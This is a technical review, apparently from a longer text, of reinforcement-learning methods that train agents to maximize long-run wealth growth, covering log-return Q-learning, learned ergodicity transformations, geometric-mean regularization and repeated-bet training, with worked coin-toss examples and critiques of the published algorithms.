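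Matsui (2010), in *Compound Reinforcement Learning*, put the logarithm directly into the learning rule. *Q-learning* keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in state s and corrects it after every step. Matsui replaced the usual reward with the log-return, so that after a bet with a relative gain of x the update becomes

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ln(1 + fx) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

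f is the fraction of wealth staked, α is the learning rate and the maximum is over the next actions a′. An existing proof that Q-learning converges to the optimal values still applies if the log-returns are bounded, which requires f to be below one and the gains to have an upper limit.

The Bellman equation in Matsui's derivation contains a slip. It takes the logarithm of the expected gain for each transition, but the growth rate requires the expected value of the logarithm. The two differ when the same transition can bring different gains, and in a game with a single state the equation as written would again favour the highest average gain. The update rule above is correct because it takes the logarithm of each observed gain before averaging.

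In Matsui's test, an agent starts with 100 dollars and chooses between two wheels of fortune 100 times. Wheel A pays back 1.50 dollars on average for each dollar staked, but it sometimes pays nothing, so its geometric mean is zero. Wheel B pays back only 1.25 dollars on average, but its geometric mean is about 1.14. Standard Q-learning, which bets one dollar at a time, learned to choose A, the better wheel for fixed bets. The compound version, which bets 99% of its wealth each time, learned to choose B, which is better when bets scale with wealth.

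The result depends on fixing the stake at 99%, though. When the stake is small enough, fluctuations hardly matter and wheel A also has the higher growth rate, so the agent should ideally choose the wheel and the stake together. *Optimizing Betting Fraction in Compound Reinforcement Learning* (Matsui, Goto and colleagues, 2012) later proposed a method for optimizing the stake, and *Learning to optimize investment ratios and risk-aware behavior in Compound Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inden and Matsui, 2022) did so for agents based on neural networks.

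Log-returns have also become a common reward in portfolio management, usually alongside other objectives. *Robust Log-Optimal Strategy with Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trains a network to increase the portfolio's log-return, predict it accurately and stay close to the portfolio that would have been best in hindsight. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025), the agent chooses portfolio weights, as in earlier work by Jiang and colleagues (2017). The paper uses log-returns because compound returns do not add up from step to step, and it also trains agents on the Sharpe ratio and a measure of downside risk. Neither paper needs ergodicity theory to justify the logarithm.

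*Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management* (2019) objects that log-returns reflect only profit and ignore risk, so agents trained on them should be highly volatile. The prediction is reasonable, since even with the Kelly stake the coin toss changes wealth by 10% or more in every round. But log-returns don't ignore risk entirely, because the logarithm penalizes fluctuations to the extent that they reduce long-run growth. Many investors want to avoid fluctuations more than that.

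*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) uses the same method for choosing a stake outside reinforcement learning. Its monitor bets repeatedly while a system runs and sets each stake to the one that would have maximized its past log-returns. The paper proves that if the stake λ is small enough, the expected log-return is at least λμ − λ²q, where μ is the expected gain per unit staked and q is the expected squared gain. For the coin toss, μ = 0.05 and q = 0.205, so this bound guarantees growth for any stake below 0.24, about half the true limit. The paper also notes that the best stake for past bets may be wrong for the next one, and that staking too much can then lose most of the wealth. An agent that learns its stake from a limited number of episodes runs the same risk.

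### Zero and negative wealth

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the log-return is not finite if the agent loses everything. *Kelly Criterion* (2020) states two conditions under which wealth has a well-defined long-run growth rate for any fraction staked, up to all of it. No bet may lose more than the amount staked, and the logarithm of 1 + x, where x is the return per unit staked, must have a finite expected value. The coin toss meets both conditions because even a full stake leaves 60% of wealth after tails. Kelly's own game fails the second condition because a wrong tip loses the whole stake, but it still has a finite growth rate when the player stakes any fraction below one.

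A single total loss gives the learning algorithm a reward of minus infinity. This makes the estimated value of that action minus infinity, and no number of later wins can raise it again. In theory, that estimate is correct for a bet that will bankrupt any player who keeps taking it. But the algorithm then treats a 1% risk of ruin the same as a 10% risk, as in average-reward learning.

Matsui avoids the problem by keeping the stake below 100% of wealth. The limit on the stake then determines how much a total loss counts. Losing a stake of 99% gives a reward of ln 0.01 ≈ −4.6, and losing a stake of 99.9% gives −6.9. This matters in applications such as *Global Government Bonds Selection Using Compound Reinforcement Learning* (Matsui, Goto and colleagues, 2011), where the agent chooses between government bonds based on their yields and probabilities of default.

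Adding a constant c to wealth before taking the logarithm, another obvious fix, changes the best stake. In the coin toss, an agent that looks one round ahead would then bet a quarter of the sum of its wealth and c. With a wealth of 100 and c = 100, it bets 50, and staking half its wealth every round gives zero long-run growth. If its wealth falls to a third of c or less, it stakes everything. The constant is harmless only while it is small compared with the agent's wealth, so it does the most damage when the agent is close to ruin.

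Many reinforcement learning tasks have negative returns from the start, so the logarithm is undefined. For example, a robot arm that receives the negative of its distance from a target never has a positive total. Even with positive returns, the logarithm is the wrong choice if rewards are additive. In the earlier game with fixed wins of 50 and losses of 40, playing is profitable over a long run. But for a player with 100, the expected log-return of one round is −0.053, the same as in the original coin toss with a full stake, so an agent that looks one round ahead would not play. The logarithm suits rewards that compound in proportion to wealth. When the designer does not know how rewards depend on the return, the transformation has to be estimated from data.

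## Learning an ergodicity transformation from observed returns

The logarithm works for the coin toss because the changes in the logarithm of the return from one step to the next form an ergodic process. An increasing function of the return with this property is called an *ergodicity transformation*, written h. If the designer has a formula for how the return evolves, they can sometimes derive h using calculus. Without a formula, they have to estimate h from the returns the agent collects.

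### Deriving the transformation from a formula

Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, derive h for returns that change continuously. They look for a function that rises at a constant average rate, with constant noise:

dh = m dt + s dW.

Here m is the average rise in h per unit of time, s is the size of the noise, and dW is the same random noise as in geometric Brownian motion. Changes in h over separate intervals of equal length are then independent and have the same distribution, so they are ergodic, with an average of m per unit of time.

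Since h is increasing, the larger of two returns also has the larger h. If h grows faster under policy A than under policy B, the probability that A has the higher return approaches one as the runs get longer. This comparison requires the same h for both policies.

Now suppose that the average change a and the noise b both depend on the current return R:

dR = a(R) dt + b(R) dW.

*Itô's lemma*, the chain rule for random processes, turns this into an equation for h:

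dh = [a h′ + ½ b² h″] dt + b h′ dW,

where h′ and h″ are the first and second derivatives of h. The term with h″ appears because gains and losses of equal size do not cancel on a curved function. The noise in h is constant if b h′ equals s, so

h′ = s/b.

The transformation is therefore steep where the return hardly fluctuates and flat where it fluctuates strongly. Integrating s/b gives h itself. The average rise in h must be constant too, and inserting h′ = s/b into the bracket shows that this requires

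a = b (m/s + b′/2).

For any given noise b, this leaves only one free number, m/s, in the formula for the average change. Three cases show what the condition allows, with c standing for any positive constant:

| Noise b(R) | Transformation h(R), up to scale | Average change a(R) must be |
|---|---|---|
| c | R | constant |
| c√R | √R | c²/4 plus a multiple of √R |
| cR | ln R | proportional to R |

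Peters and Gell-Mann had already matched the linear function to additive rewards and the logarithm to multiplicative ones. The square root matches a process between these two, whose fluctuations grow with wealth but less than proportionally. Cramer had proposed the square root in 1728 as a *utility function*, a function that measures how much a person values a given amount of wealth.

Geometric Brownian motion always meets the condition. Its average change is μR and its noise is σR, so h is the logarithm. With s = σ, the condition gives m = μ − σ²/2, which is the time-average growth rate found earlier.

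### Processes with no exact transformation

Most combinations of average change and noise fail the condition. Consider an investor who also earns a salary of c per unit of time:

dR = (c + μR) dt + σR dW.

The noise is proportional to wealth R, so h would have to be the logarithm. But log wealth rises at an average rate of c/R + μ − σ²/2, which depends on R because the salary c matters more to someone with small savings. No other function works, since the noise already determines h up to scale.

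The logarithm can still be useful if the investments would grow in the long run without the salary. Wealth then eventually becomes so large that the salary hardly matters, and log wealth grows at μ − σ²/2. If the investments would shrink without the salary, the salary keeps wealth within a stable distribution. The long-run growth of log wealth is then zero for every salary, so it cannot be used to compare salaries.

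Baumann and colleagues write that the two averages agree only if the changes are independent and have the same distribution at every step. This condition is stricter than necessary, and Peters and Adamou claim only that it is sufficient. The robot that alternates between working and charging has ergodic rewards even though each reward depends on the one before. A process may therefore have a transformation whose changes are ergodic even if no h makes them independent and identically distributed.

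The return can also jump instead of moving continuously. In the coin toss, wealth jumps each round, but the changes in its logarithm are independent and have the same distribution. For such cases, Baumann and colleagues allow any random variable with finite variance in place of the continuous noise.

### Estimating the transformation from data

In reinforcement learning, the designer seldom has formulas for a and b. Baumann and colleagues therefore estimate the size of the fluctuations at each level of the return and calculate h from this estimate. They use the formula for a *variance-stabilizing transformation*, which Bartlett described in 1947:

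h(x) = ∫ du/√v(u), integrated up to x.

In this version, v(u) is the variance of the next change in the return when the current return is u. A small change ΔR in the return changes h by about h′(R)ΔR. Since h′ = 1/√v, the change in h has a standard deviation of about one at every level of the return. The formula is the same as h′ = s/b, because b measures the standard deviation of the fluctuations. The algorithm thus makes the noise in h constant but does not check whether the average rise in h is also constant.

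It works as follows:

1. Run a policy and record the return at every step.
2. Square each change, (R(t+1) − R(t))², and take the logarithm.
3. Plot these logarithms against the current return R(t) and fit a smooth curve ℓ(u).
4. Integrate exp(−ℓ(u)/2) to get h. The exponential undoes the logarithm, and the factor −½ gives one over the square root.
5. Train the agent on the changes h(R(t+1)) − h(R(t)) instead of the original rewards.

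For the third step, Baumann and colleagues use LOESS (*locally estimated scatterplot smoothing*). To find the height of the curve at a return of 80, LOESS fits a straight line or a parabola to the recorded points nearest to 80, perhaps the nearest third of the data, giving the closest ones the most weight. The height of that line or parabola at 80 is the estimate. Repeating this at other returns gives the whole curve, so the designer doesn't have to guess its formula. Using more points in each fit makes the curve smoother but can flatten real bends, while using fewer makes it follow noise.

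Taking the logarithm before fitting ensures that the estimated squared change is positive, so its square root always exists. However, a change of exactly zero has no finite logarithm, so a run in which the agent never bets cannot be used to estimate h. Using squared changes instead of the variance also avoids having to subtract the mean change, which may itself vary with the return and would need its own curve.

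Baumann and colleagues show that if an exact h exists, squared changes are approximately proportional to the variance. In the coin toss with a full stake, the mean squared change is 0.205R² and the variance is 0.2025R², so either gives the same shape. Without an exact h, the two can differ greatly. A robot that earns exactly 80 points on every trip has zero variance but a squared change of 6,400.

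For the coin toss, we can calculate the transformation the algorithm should find. With a full stake, the logarithm of the squared change is ln(0.25R²) after heads and ln(0.16R²) after tails, which averages ln(0.2R²). The slope of h is therefore 1/(0.447u), so h(u) = 2.24 ln u, which is again the logarithm apart from a constant factor.

### Constant variance and independent changes

Independent changes with the same distribution have constant variance, but the reverse is not always true. With data from the salaried investor, the algorithm would learn a transformation close to the logarithm. This would make the variance of the noise constant, but the average rise would still depend on wealth. Baumann and colleagues accept constant variance as an approximation because it is hard to tell from real data whether changes are independent.

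As with log-returns, the changes in h add up to h(R(T)) − h(R(0)) over an episode, so the agent maximizes the expected value of h at the end of the episode. This matches long-run growth if h is an ergodicity transformation. If h is only approximate, the agent maximizes the expected value of some other function of its final return, and constant variance alone does not guarantee that this leads to the fastest growth.

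### The coin toss with a learned transformation

Baumann and colleagues recorded one run of the coin toss with a full stake, estimated h once from this run, and then trained PPO on the changes in h. They tested the resulting policy in the same way as the earlier ones. Median final wealth was about 17,517, roughly 3 times as high as with exact log-returns, and mean final wealth was about 956,884, roughly 60 times as high.

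The higher figures do not mean that the learned transformation is a better target than the logarithm, because both agents fell well short of the median for a constant Kelly stake, which maximizes the expected logarithm exactly. The agent with the learned transformation had roughly the same median as a constant stake of either 0.15 or 0.35 would give. At 0.15, expected wealth is about 176,000, while 100 runs at 0.35 would typically average tens of millions. The reported mean lies between these figures, so the agent probably staked somewhat more than 0.15 or varied its stake. It seems to have underbet less than the agent trained on log-returns, but with only one published policy for each reward, the difference could easily be due to chance in training.

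The result is still encouraging because the algorithm did not have the formula for the game. However, its data source was convenient, because a full stake changes wealth so much that one run covers many levels of it. With real money, the same run would almost certainly have ruined the player.

The run also provides little information about high levels of wealth. In at least half of all full-stake runs, wealth never exceeds 400, and at most about 7% of runs reach 17,500. The trained agent therefore spends much of its time at levels where there are probably no data, so its behaviour there depends on how the program extends the curve. If h continued as a straight line, for example, an agent far above the observed range would do best to stake everything.

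### Ergodic REINFORCE

One estimate of h is enough for the coin toss because changing the stake changes the size of the fluctuations but not the shape of h. In other environments, a new policy may change the shape too. Baumann and colleagues therefore combined their method with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that runs a whole episode before updating the policy. The update makes the actions in the episode more likely in proportion to the episode's score.

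Their version, *ergodic REINFORCE*, estimates a new h from every episode. The score is the average change in h per step,

[h(R(K)) − h(R(0))]/K,

where K is the number of steps. Baumann and colleagues tested it on cart-pole and on reacher, a simulated robot arm, and reported better returns than with standard REINFORCE on both.

The printed pseudocode for ergodic REINFORCE does not match the definition of h. By the definition, the program should integrate one over the square root of the estimated squared change, but the pseudocode integrates the exponential of the squared change. In the coin toss with a full stake, the squared change at a wealth of 100 averages 2,050, and the exponential of 2,050 has nearly 900 digits, which is far too large for a computer's standard number format.

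The exponent is probably missing a logarithm, since the exponential of the logarithm of the squared change is just the squared change. But integrating the squared change would still give the wrong transformation. In the coin toss, h would be proportional to the cube of wealth, and its expected value would rise by 80% a round with a full stake. An agent trained on h would stake everything, as it would if it maximized expected wealth.

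The limits of the integral are also wrong. They run over the time steps of the whole episode instead of over the return, which would make h the same at every step and all its changes zero. These are probably printing errors, at least for the coin toss, where the learned transformation led to sensible stakes. The summary of the algorithm in the 2026 tutorial by Baumann and colleagues omits the step between the LOESS fit and the finished h, so it is unclear from the published descriptions which formula produced the cart-pole and reacher results.

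### How refitting changes the objective

Even with the correct formula, estimating a new h for every policy creates a problem, because the scale of each h then affects which policy gets the higher score. Baumann and colleagues treat the scale as unimportant because multiplying h by a constant leaves its changes ergodic. This is correct as long as all policies share the same h.

In the coin toss, the typical change in wealth is proportional to the stake F. A run with stake F therefore gives h(u) = ln u/(0.447F), and the average change in h is

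g(F)/(0.447F),

where g(F) is the time-average growth rate. The score is now growth divided by the size of the fluctuations. For small stakes, growth is about 0.05F, so F cancels and the score approaches 0.112. For larger stakes, the losses from fluctuations reduce it. The table compares this score with the one from a single h, estimated once at full stake.

| Stake F | Score with one fixed h | Score with h refitted for each stake |
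|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0011 | 0.110 |
| 0.10 | 0.0089 | 0.089 |
| 0.25 | 0.0139 | 0.056 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | −0.118 | −0.118 |

With a fixed h, the Kelly stake of 0.25 correctly has the highest score. With refitting, the score keeps rising as the stake shrinks, so the agent would maximize it by betting as little as possible without stopping altogether. The learned-transformation experiment avoided this problem because it kept one h throughout training. Baumann and colleagues do not report testing ergodic REINFORCE on the coin toss, which would be a simple way to check whether the effect appears in practice. The effect might take many episodes to detect, because the score of a 100-round episode varies by about 0.1 by chance.

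The same problem affects additive rewards. Suppose a delivery robot can choose between a route that always earns 40 points and one that always earns 80. On the first route, every squared change is 1,600, so h rises by 1/40 per point and the score is one. On the second, h rises by 1/80 per point and the score is again one, so the robot has no reason to choose the route that earns more.

Cart-pole is an example of this, since the agent earns one point for every step it keeps the pole up. Every squared change is one, so h is a straight line, and the average change per step is the same whether the pole falls after ten steps or stays up for a hundred. If K is the number of steps played, the score doesn't depend on how well the agent balanced the pole. The agent in the experiment did learn, so the program presumably calculated the score differently, perhaps by dividing by a fixed episode length.

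A designer could partly solve the problem by fixing the scale, for instance by requiring h to have a slope of one at a wealth of 100. In the coin toss, every stake would then give the same function, 100 ln u, and the score would rank stakes by growth again. The two delivery routes would score 40 and 80.

Fixing the scale of h does not make scores comparable if the policies lead to curves of different shapes. Suppose one player of the coin toss always wins 50 or loses 40, as in the additive game, while another stakes a quarter of their wealth each round. The first player's h is linear and the second's is logarithmic. If both curves are scaled to have a slope of one at a wealth of 100, the players' scores are 5 and 0.62, although the second player is typically ahead after about 540 rounds and the gap then grows exponentially. A fair comparison needs the same h for both players, as in Peters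 and Adamou's argument.

### Other limitations

The algorithm needs a recorded run of returns before it can estimate h. This suits REINFORCE, which updates only at the end of each episode. Many other algorithms, such as Q-learning, update their estimates after every step, and Baumann and colleagues leave open how to refit h within them. PPO could use the learned transformation in the coin toss only because h was ready before training began and did not have to change. Repeated fitting also takes computing time, and they say that researchers still need to weigh the extra computation against any gain in robustness.

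Another limitation is that h depends only on the return. A company might earn fixed fees in some months and reinvest all its capital in others. Fluctuations would be independent of wealth in the fee months and proportional to it in the investment months, but LOESS would fit one curve to both. In their 2026 tutorial, Baumann and colleagues expect complex environments to need a transformation that varies with the agent's state and actions. They also note that the current method learns h separately from the policy, and that learning both together would be even harder.

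## Adding a geometric-mean estimate of growth to Q-learning

A designer can also train an agent for growth without first learning a transformation. In *Beyond expected value*, Sheng and Baumann (2025) estimate growth from the latest few rewards and add this estimate to the usual objective. The agent can then learn during a run, before it has a complete record of returns.

### The mixed objective

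Their agent looks for the policy π that maximizes

(1 − λ) E_π[r(0) + γr(1) + γ²r(2) + …] + λG_π.

The first part is the expected discounted return, and G_π is the time-average growth rate under π. The weight λ ranges from 0, which gives the standard objective, to 1, which counts only growth. Sheng and Baumann define G_π as the long-run average change in an ergodicity transformation of the return, so for compounding wealth it is the average log-return. They assume such a transformation exists, but the agent doesn't need to be given it.

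The two parts have different units, which makes λ hard to interpret. In the coin toss, the expected gain is in dollars, while the growth rate is a pure number per round. If the first part includes only the next round's expected gain, an agent with 100 dollars would stake everything for any λ up to 0.97. Measuring the same wealth in cents would raise that limit to 0.9997. Over an endless game with γ = 0.99, the first part becomes infinite once the stake exceeds about 0.2, and no weight below one on growth can offset it.

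### Growth when drift and volatility depend on the state

The theory behind the method starts from geometric Brownian motion, but lets the average growth μ and the size of the fluctuations σ change with the agent's state. Sheng and Baumann's Proposition 1 says that if the policy is fixed and the states form an ergodic chain, the time-average growth rate is

g = Σ d_i (μ_i − σ_i²/2),

where d_i is the long-run share of time in state i.

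To derive this, we split a run into periods in which the state stays the same. During a period of length t in state i, log wealth changes by (μ_i − σ_i²/2)t plus noise with variance σ_i²t. Adding the periods and dividing by the total time gives two terms. The first approaches the weighted average above, because the share of time in each state i approaches d_i. The second is the average noise, whose variance shrinks in proportion to one over the total time.

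Suppose an investor's market is either calm, with μ = 0.08 and σ = 0.2, or turbulent, with μ = 0.10 and σ = 0.6. Wealth grows at 0.06 in the calm state and −0.08 in the turbulent one. If the market is calm 70% of the time, long-run growth is

0.7 × 0.06 + 0.3 × (−0.08) = 0.018.

A policy that splits its time equally between the two states raises the average μ from 0.086 to 0.09, but its growth rate falls to −0.01.

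The noise takes a long time to average out. With 70% calm, the measured growth rate has a standard deviation of about 0.012 after 1,000 units of time, not far below the growth rate. After two units, it is 0.26, or 14 times the growth rate, so a short window contains almost no information about long-run growth.

Sheng and Baumann then equate the *geometric mean* of wealth growth, [R(T+n)/R(T)]^(1/n), with g. It approaches e^g, the factor by which wealth grows per step. In the example, g is 0.018, so this factor is 1.018. A factor of 0.018 would mean losing 98% of wealth in each step.

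### The regularized Bellman operator

*Multi-step* Q-learning collects N rewards before each update instead of one:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r(t) + γr(t+1) + … + γ^(N−1) r(t+N−1) + γ^N max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here s′ is the state N steps later. The agent relies more on observed rewards and less on its own estimate of what follows.

Behind such updates lies a *Bellman operator*, a rule that turns one complete table of Q-values into another. Sheng and Baumann add growth to it as a *regularizer*, an extra term that steers learning. For a single step, their operator is

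(TQ)(s, a) = E[(1 − λ)r(s, a) + (1 − γ)λG + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where G is the growth rate of the best policy under the mixed objective. The factor 1 − γ ensures that G counts only once in total, since (1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 1. The N-step version applies the rule N times.

They prove that N applications of this operator shrink the largest difference between any two tables to at most γ^N of its former size, which makes the operator a *contraction*. With γ = 0.99 and N = 5, the difference shrinks by at least 4.9%. Applying the operator repeatedly therefore leads from any starting table to the same final one, called the *fixed point*.

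The proof assumes that G is known, and G cancels out when one table is subtracted from the other. Any other fixed number in place of G would give the same guarantee, so convergence alone doesn't show that the agent is maximizing the right thing. *General non-linear Bellman equations* (van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues, 2019) similarly notes that the usual convergence results still hold for transformed rewards if the transformation is bounded, but that the values the algorithm converges to depend on the transformation.

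In this case, the final table can lead to the wrong policy. In an ergodic chain, the first action has no effect on long-run growth, so the operator adds the same amount to the value of every action, and their ranking depends only on expected return. Suppose a cautious policy has an expected return of 8 and a growth term of 5, while a reckless one has 10 and 0. With λ = 0.5, the mixed objective is 6.5 for the cautious policy and 5 for the reckless one. However, the operator uses the cautious policy's growth term for both, so the reckless policy gets 7.5 and ranks higher.

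Sheng and Baumann state that the fixed point gives the value of the best policy under the mixed objective. For λ below 1, this is true only if that policy also has the highest expected return. At λ = 1, every action has the same value, G, so the table can't be used to choose between them.

The proof also assumes finitely many states and rewards that depend only on the state and action. Such rewards are bounded, so their time average already equals their expected value when the chain is ergodic. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover compounding wealth, the case that motivated the method.

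### Estimating growth from a few rewards

In practice the agent does not know G. The practical algorithm adds up the rewards in a window of N steps, S = r(t) + … + r(t+N−1), and calculates what Sheng and Baumann call the *modified geometric mean*:

Ĝ = sgn(S) |S|^(1/N).

The sign function sgn(S) is 1 for a positive sum and −1 for a negative one, so the formula also works for losses. It compresses large sums and enlarges those below one:

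| Sum of rewards S | Ĝ with N = 2 | Ĝ with N = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | −10 | −2.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 6.3 |

The multi-step update then replaces the discounted sum of the N rewards with

(1 − λ)[r(t) + … + γ^(N−1) r(t+N−1)] + λ(1 − γ^N)Ĝ.

The printed algorithm omits the γ^N in front of the next Q-value, and without it the values could grow without limit. A setting determines whether the next window overlaps the last one or starts after it.

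The factor 1 − γ^N can make the growth term very small. In cart-pole, where Sheng and Baumann used N = 5, the sum is 5 while the pole stays up and Ĝ is 1.38. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.5, the growth term contributes about 1.4% of the reward in each update. They still report better median results than standard multi-step Q-learning for most values of λ, in both cart-pole and Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task.

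### A root of a sum and a ratio of wealth

The modified geometric mean is the Nth root of a sum of rewards, which in the coin toss is the change in wealth. A true geometric mean is the Nth root of the ratio of final wealth to initial wealth. If a player with 100 stakes everything and gets two heads, the rewards are 50 and 75, so Ĝ = √125 ≈ 11.2, while the true geometric mean is √(225/100) = 1.5. If the player starts with 200 instead, Ĝ rises to about 15.8, but the geometric mean is still 1.5. In general, doubling all wealth multiplies Ĝ by 2^(1/N) but does not change the growth rate.

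Sheng and Baumann avoid the ratio because dividing one negative return by another gives a positive number, which could make a decline look like growth. Their formula gets the direction right within each window. In very long windows, the effect of scale fades, and Ĝ approaches e^g if wealth keeps growing. If wealth shrinks towards zero, Ĝ approaches −1 regardless of how fast wealth shrinks. Convergence is also slow. For a player who starts with 100 and bets the Kelly stake, a typical window of 100 rounds gives Ĝ ≈ 1.046, which would mean 4.6% growth a round instead of the true 0.6%.

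Even so, the formula can lead to sensible bets. The table shows the fixed stake in the coin toss that has the highest expected score over one window when the score is the modified geometric mean, and when it is the root of the wealth ratio. The Kelly stake is 0.25, and wealth stops growing at a stake of 0.5.

| Window N | Best stake, modified geometric mean | Best stake, root of the wealth ratio |
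|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

Both scores reduce the influence of rare, very large wins enough to discourage a full stake. The best stake under the ratio steadily approaches the Kelly stake as the window grows. It is too high in short windows because averaging a root over many runs still gives lucky runs too much weight, which the logarithm avoids at any window length. The best stake under the modified geometric mean changes irregularly as the window grows, so it is close to the Kelly stake at N = 4 only by coincidence in this game. An agent that looks beyond the current window would also bet more, because a win raises the scores of all later windows. With N = 2 and γ = 0.99, its best fixed stake is about 0.40.

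These figures fit the result in Baumann and colleagues' 2026 tutorial, which reports that an agent using the algorithm on the coin toss with λ = 1 learned a winning strategy. The tutorial plots individual runs but doesn't give the stake or the median final wealth, so readers can't tell how close the agent came to the Kelly stake. The agent's success must come from the practical estimate, since the idealized operator ranks all actions equally at λ = 1.

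The formula works less well for choices between losses. Suppose an agent with 100 must either lose 36 for certain or take a 50% chance of losing everything. With N = 2, the certain loss scores −6 and the gamble scores −5 on average, so the agent takes the gamble even though its expected loss is larger. An agent that keeps taking this gamble will go broke.

### Other ways of compressing rewards

Reinforcement learning researchers often compress rewards simply because neural networks have trouble with numbers of very different sizes. DQN, an early program combining Q-learning with a neural network, clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot et al., 2018) points out that a bowling agent then has no reason to prefer knocking down ten pins to knocking down one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that such an agent maximizes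 how often it gets a positive reward instead of how much it collects. The modified geometric mean also makes additive rewards of different sizes harder to distinguish when N is large, because the N-th root of any steadily growing positive sum approaches one.

Pohlen and colleagues compress the Q-values instead, using the function

h(z) = sgn(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z.

This turns 100 into 10.05, almost the same as the modified geometric mean with N = 2. But their algorithm reverses h before adding the next reward and applies it again afterwards, so it still adds up rewards at full size. They prove that the best policy stays the same if the environment is deterministic.

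Sheng and Baumann's algorithm never reverses the root, which can change which policy is best even when outcomes aren't random. Suppose an agent can earn 100 points in one window and nothing in the next, or 36 in each. With N = 2, λ = 1 and little discounting, the first plan scores 10 and the second scores 12, although the second earns 28 fewer points. By contrast, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes DreamerV3, an agent that learns by imagining future events and reverses its compression. Its network predicts a logarithmic version of each target, and the program converts the prediction back before using it.

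When outcomes are random, compressing values can make an agent cautious even if it doesn't estimate growth. Van Hasselt and colleagues compare a certain future value of 1 with a probability p of getting 2/p. An ordinary agent always prefers the gamble, which is worth twice as much on average. They replace the usual discounting with a function that shrinks large values more than small ones, such as √(v + 1) − 1. For p = 1%, the certain option is now worth 0.41 and the gamble only 0.13. An agent trained with the modified geometric mean may avoid risky bets because of the root alone, so its caution is not evidence that it has measured growth.

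Other methods keep the ratio of later to earlier wealth. *KellyBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents bet on a season of matches, uses the log-return after each matchday as the reward, so the reward doesn't depend on the size of the agent's bankroll, only on the proportion gained or lost. *Avalon-M1* (2026) avoids the logarithm's unlimited penalty for ruin by comparing several runs and weighting each in proportion to X^β, where X is final wealth divided by starting wealth. A total loss gets a weight of zero instead of a score of minus infinity, and the method approaches Kelly's objective as β approaches zero. At the β used in training, its scores ranked runs almost the same way as Kelly's objective does (rank correlation 0.96).

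### Discrete actions and tuning

Baumann and colleagues note that Sheng and Baumann's algorithm works only with a finite list of actions, because each update has to find the action with the highest Q-value. In the coin toss, an agent that can stake only multiples of 0.1 can still achieve 96% of the maximum growth by staking 0.2 or 0.3. But for a robot arm with seven joints and ten settings per joint, the list would have ten million entries.

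The designer also has to tune λ and N for each environment. N is particularly awkward because it sets the length of the growth window, the root, and the number of steps between an action and the next estimated Q-value, so changing it to speed up learning also changes the objective. The designer then needs a way to compare the resulting policies. Choosing the settings with the highest average return would bring back the expected value that the method was meant to replace, while choosing those with the highest growth requires test runs long enough to measure growth.

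## Training on repeated bets without changing the reward

A designer can also leave the reward and the algorithm unchanged and alter the training episodes, so that the agent faces the same compounding choice M times before an episode ends. Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis introduced this method, also called *temporal training*, in *Reinforcement learning in path-dependent, non-ergodic contexts* (2025) for agents that store their estimates in a table. They then tested it with neural networks in *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts* (2026).

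### Repeating one choice within an episode

When an episode contains a single bet, gains and losses don't compound because the agent starts every bet with its original wealth. With temporal training, the agent carries its wealth from each bet into the next, and its wealth resets only after M bets.

Baumann and colleagues, who include all three inventors of the method, summarize the earlier results in a 2026 tutorial. With one bet per episode, table-based agents using standard update rules maximized expected wealth. When the bet was repeated, they switched to the policy with the higher growth rate. Giving each round its own state slowed this switch, and the agents then needed *Monte Carlo updates*, which use the result of a whole episode instead of one reward plus an estimate of later rewards.

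### A safe and a risky multiplier

In the simplest test, an agent starts with a wealth of 1 and has two actions. The safe action multiplies its wealth by 1.2. The risky action halves its wealth with probability p and doubles it otherwise. The agent should take the risky action when p is close to zero and the safe one when p is close to one. The value of p at which it switches, called the *indifference point*, shows what it has learned to maximize.

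Expected wealth is the same for both actions when

0.5p + 2(1 − p) = 1.2, so p = 0.533.

The growth rates are the same when

p ln 0.5 + (1 − p) ln 2 = ln 1.2, so p = 0.368.

Between these two values, the best action depends on the objective. At p = 0.45, the risky action multiplies wealth by 1.325 on average, but by only about 1.07 per round over a long run. After 20 rounds, an agent that always takes the risky action has a median wealth of 4, while one that always takes the safe action has 38.

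Verbruggen and colleagues used a deep Q-network (DQN) that takes the agent's current wealth as its input. For each combination of p and M, they trained 40 agents for 10,000 episodes each and measured how strongly the agents preferred the safe action. With one bet per episode, the agents' indifference point was close to 0.533. With repeated bets, it moved towards 0.368 after fewer repetitions than in the table-based experiments. Verbruggen and colleagues conclude that using a neural network does not by itself correct the focus on expected wealth.

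### Choosing how much to stake

Their other test lets the agent choose a fraction f of its wealth to invest. A win triples the invested amount and a loss leaves a fifth of it, so wealth changes by a factor of 1 + 2f or 1 − 0.8f. Here p is the probability of winning. Expected wealth rises with the stake whenever p is above 0.286, so an agent that maximizes it invests everything above that point and nothing below. The Kelly stake rises gradually instead:

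f = 1.75p − 0.5,

from zero at p = 0.286 to full investment at p = 0.857. For an even chance of winning, it is 0.375.

The agent chooses a stake f once per episode and keeps it for all M rounds. Because f can take any value between 0 and 1, the experiment uses an *actor-critic* algorithm with two networks. The actor selects f, and the critic estimates the agent's usual result. If an episode ends better than the critic's estimate, the update makes the selected stake more likely, in proportion to the difference.

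Verbruggen and colleagues trained 20 agents per setting for 100,000 episodes, with a starting wealth of 10 and the number of rounds, M, set to 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20. With one round, the agents came close to the all-or-nothing policy. As M rose, the average squared difference between their stakes and the Kelly stake fell. The paper calls the final match near-perfect and says it remained strong with relatively few repetitions.

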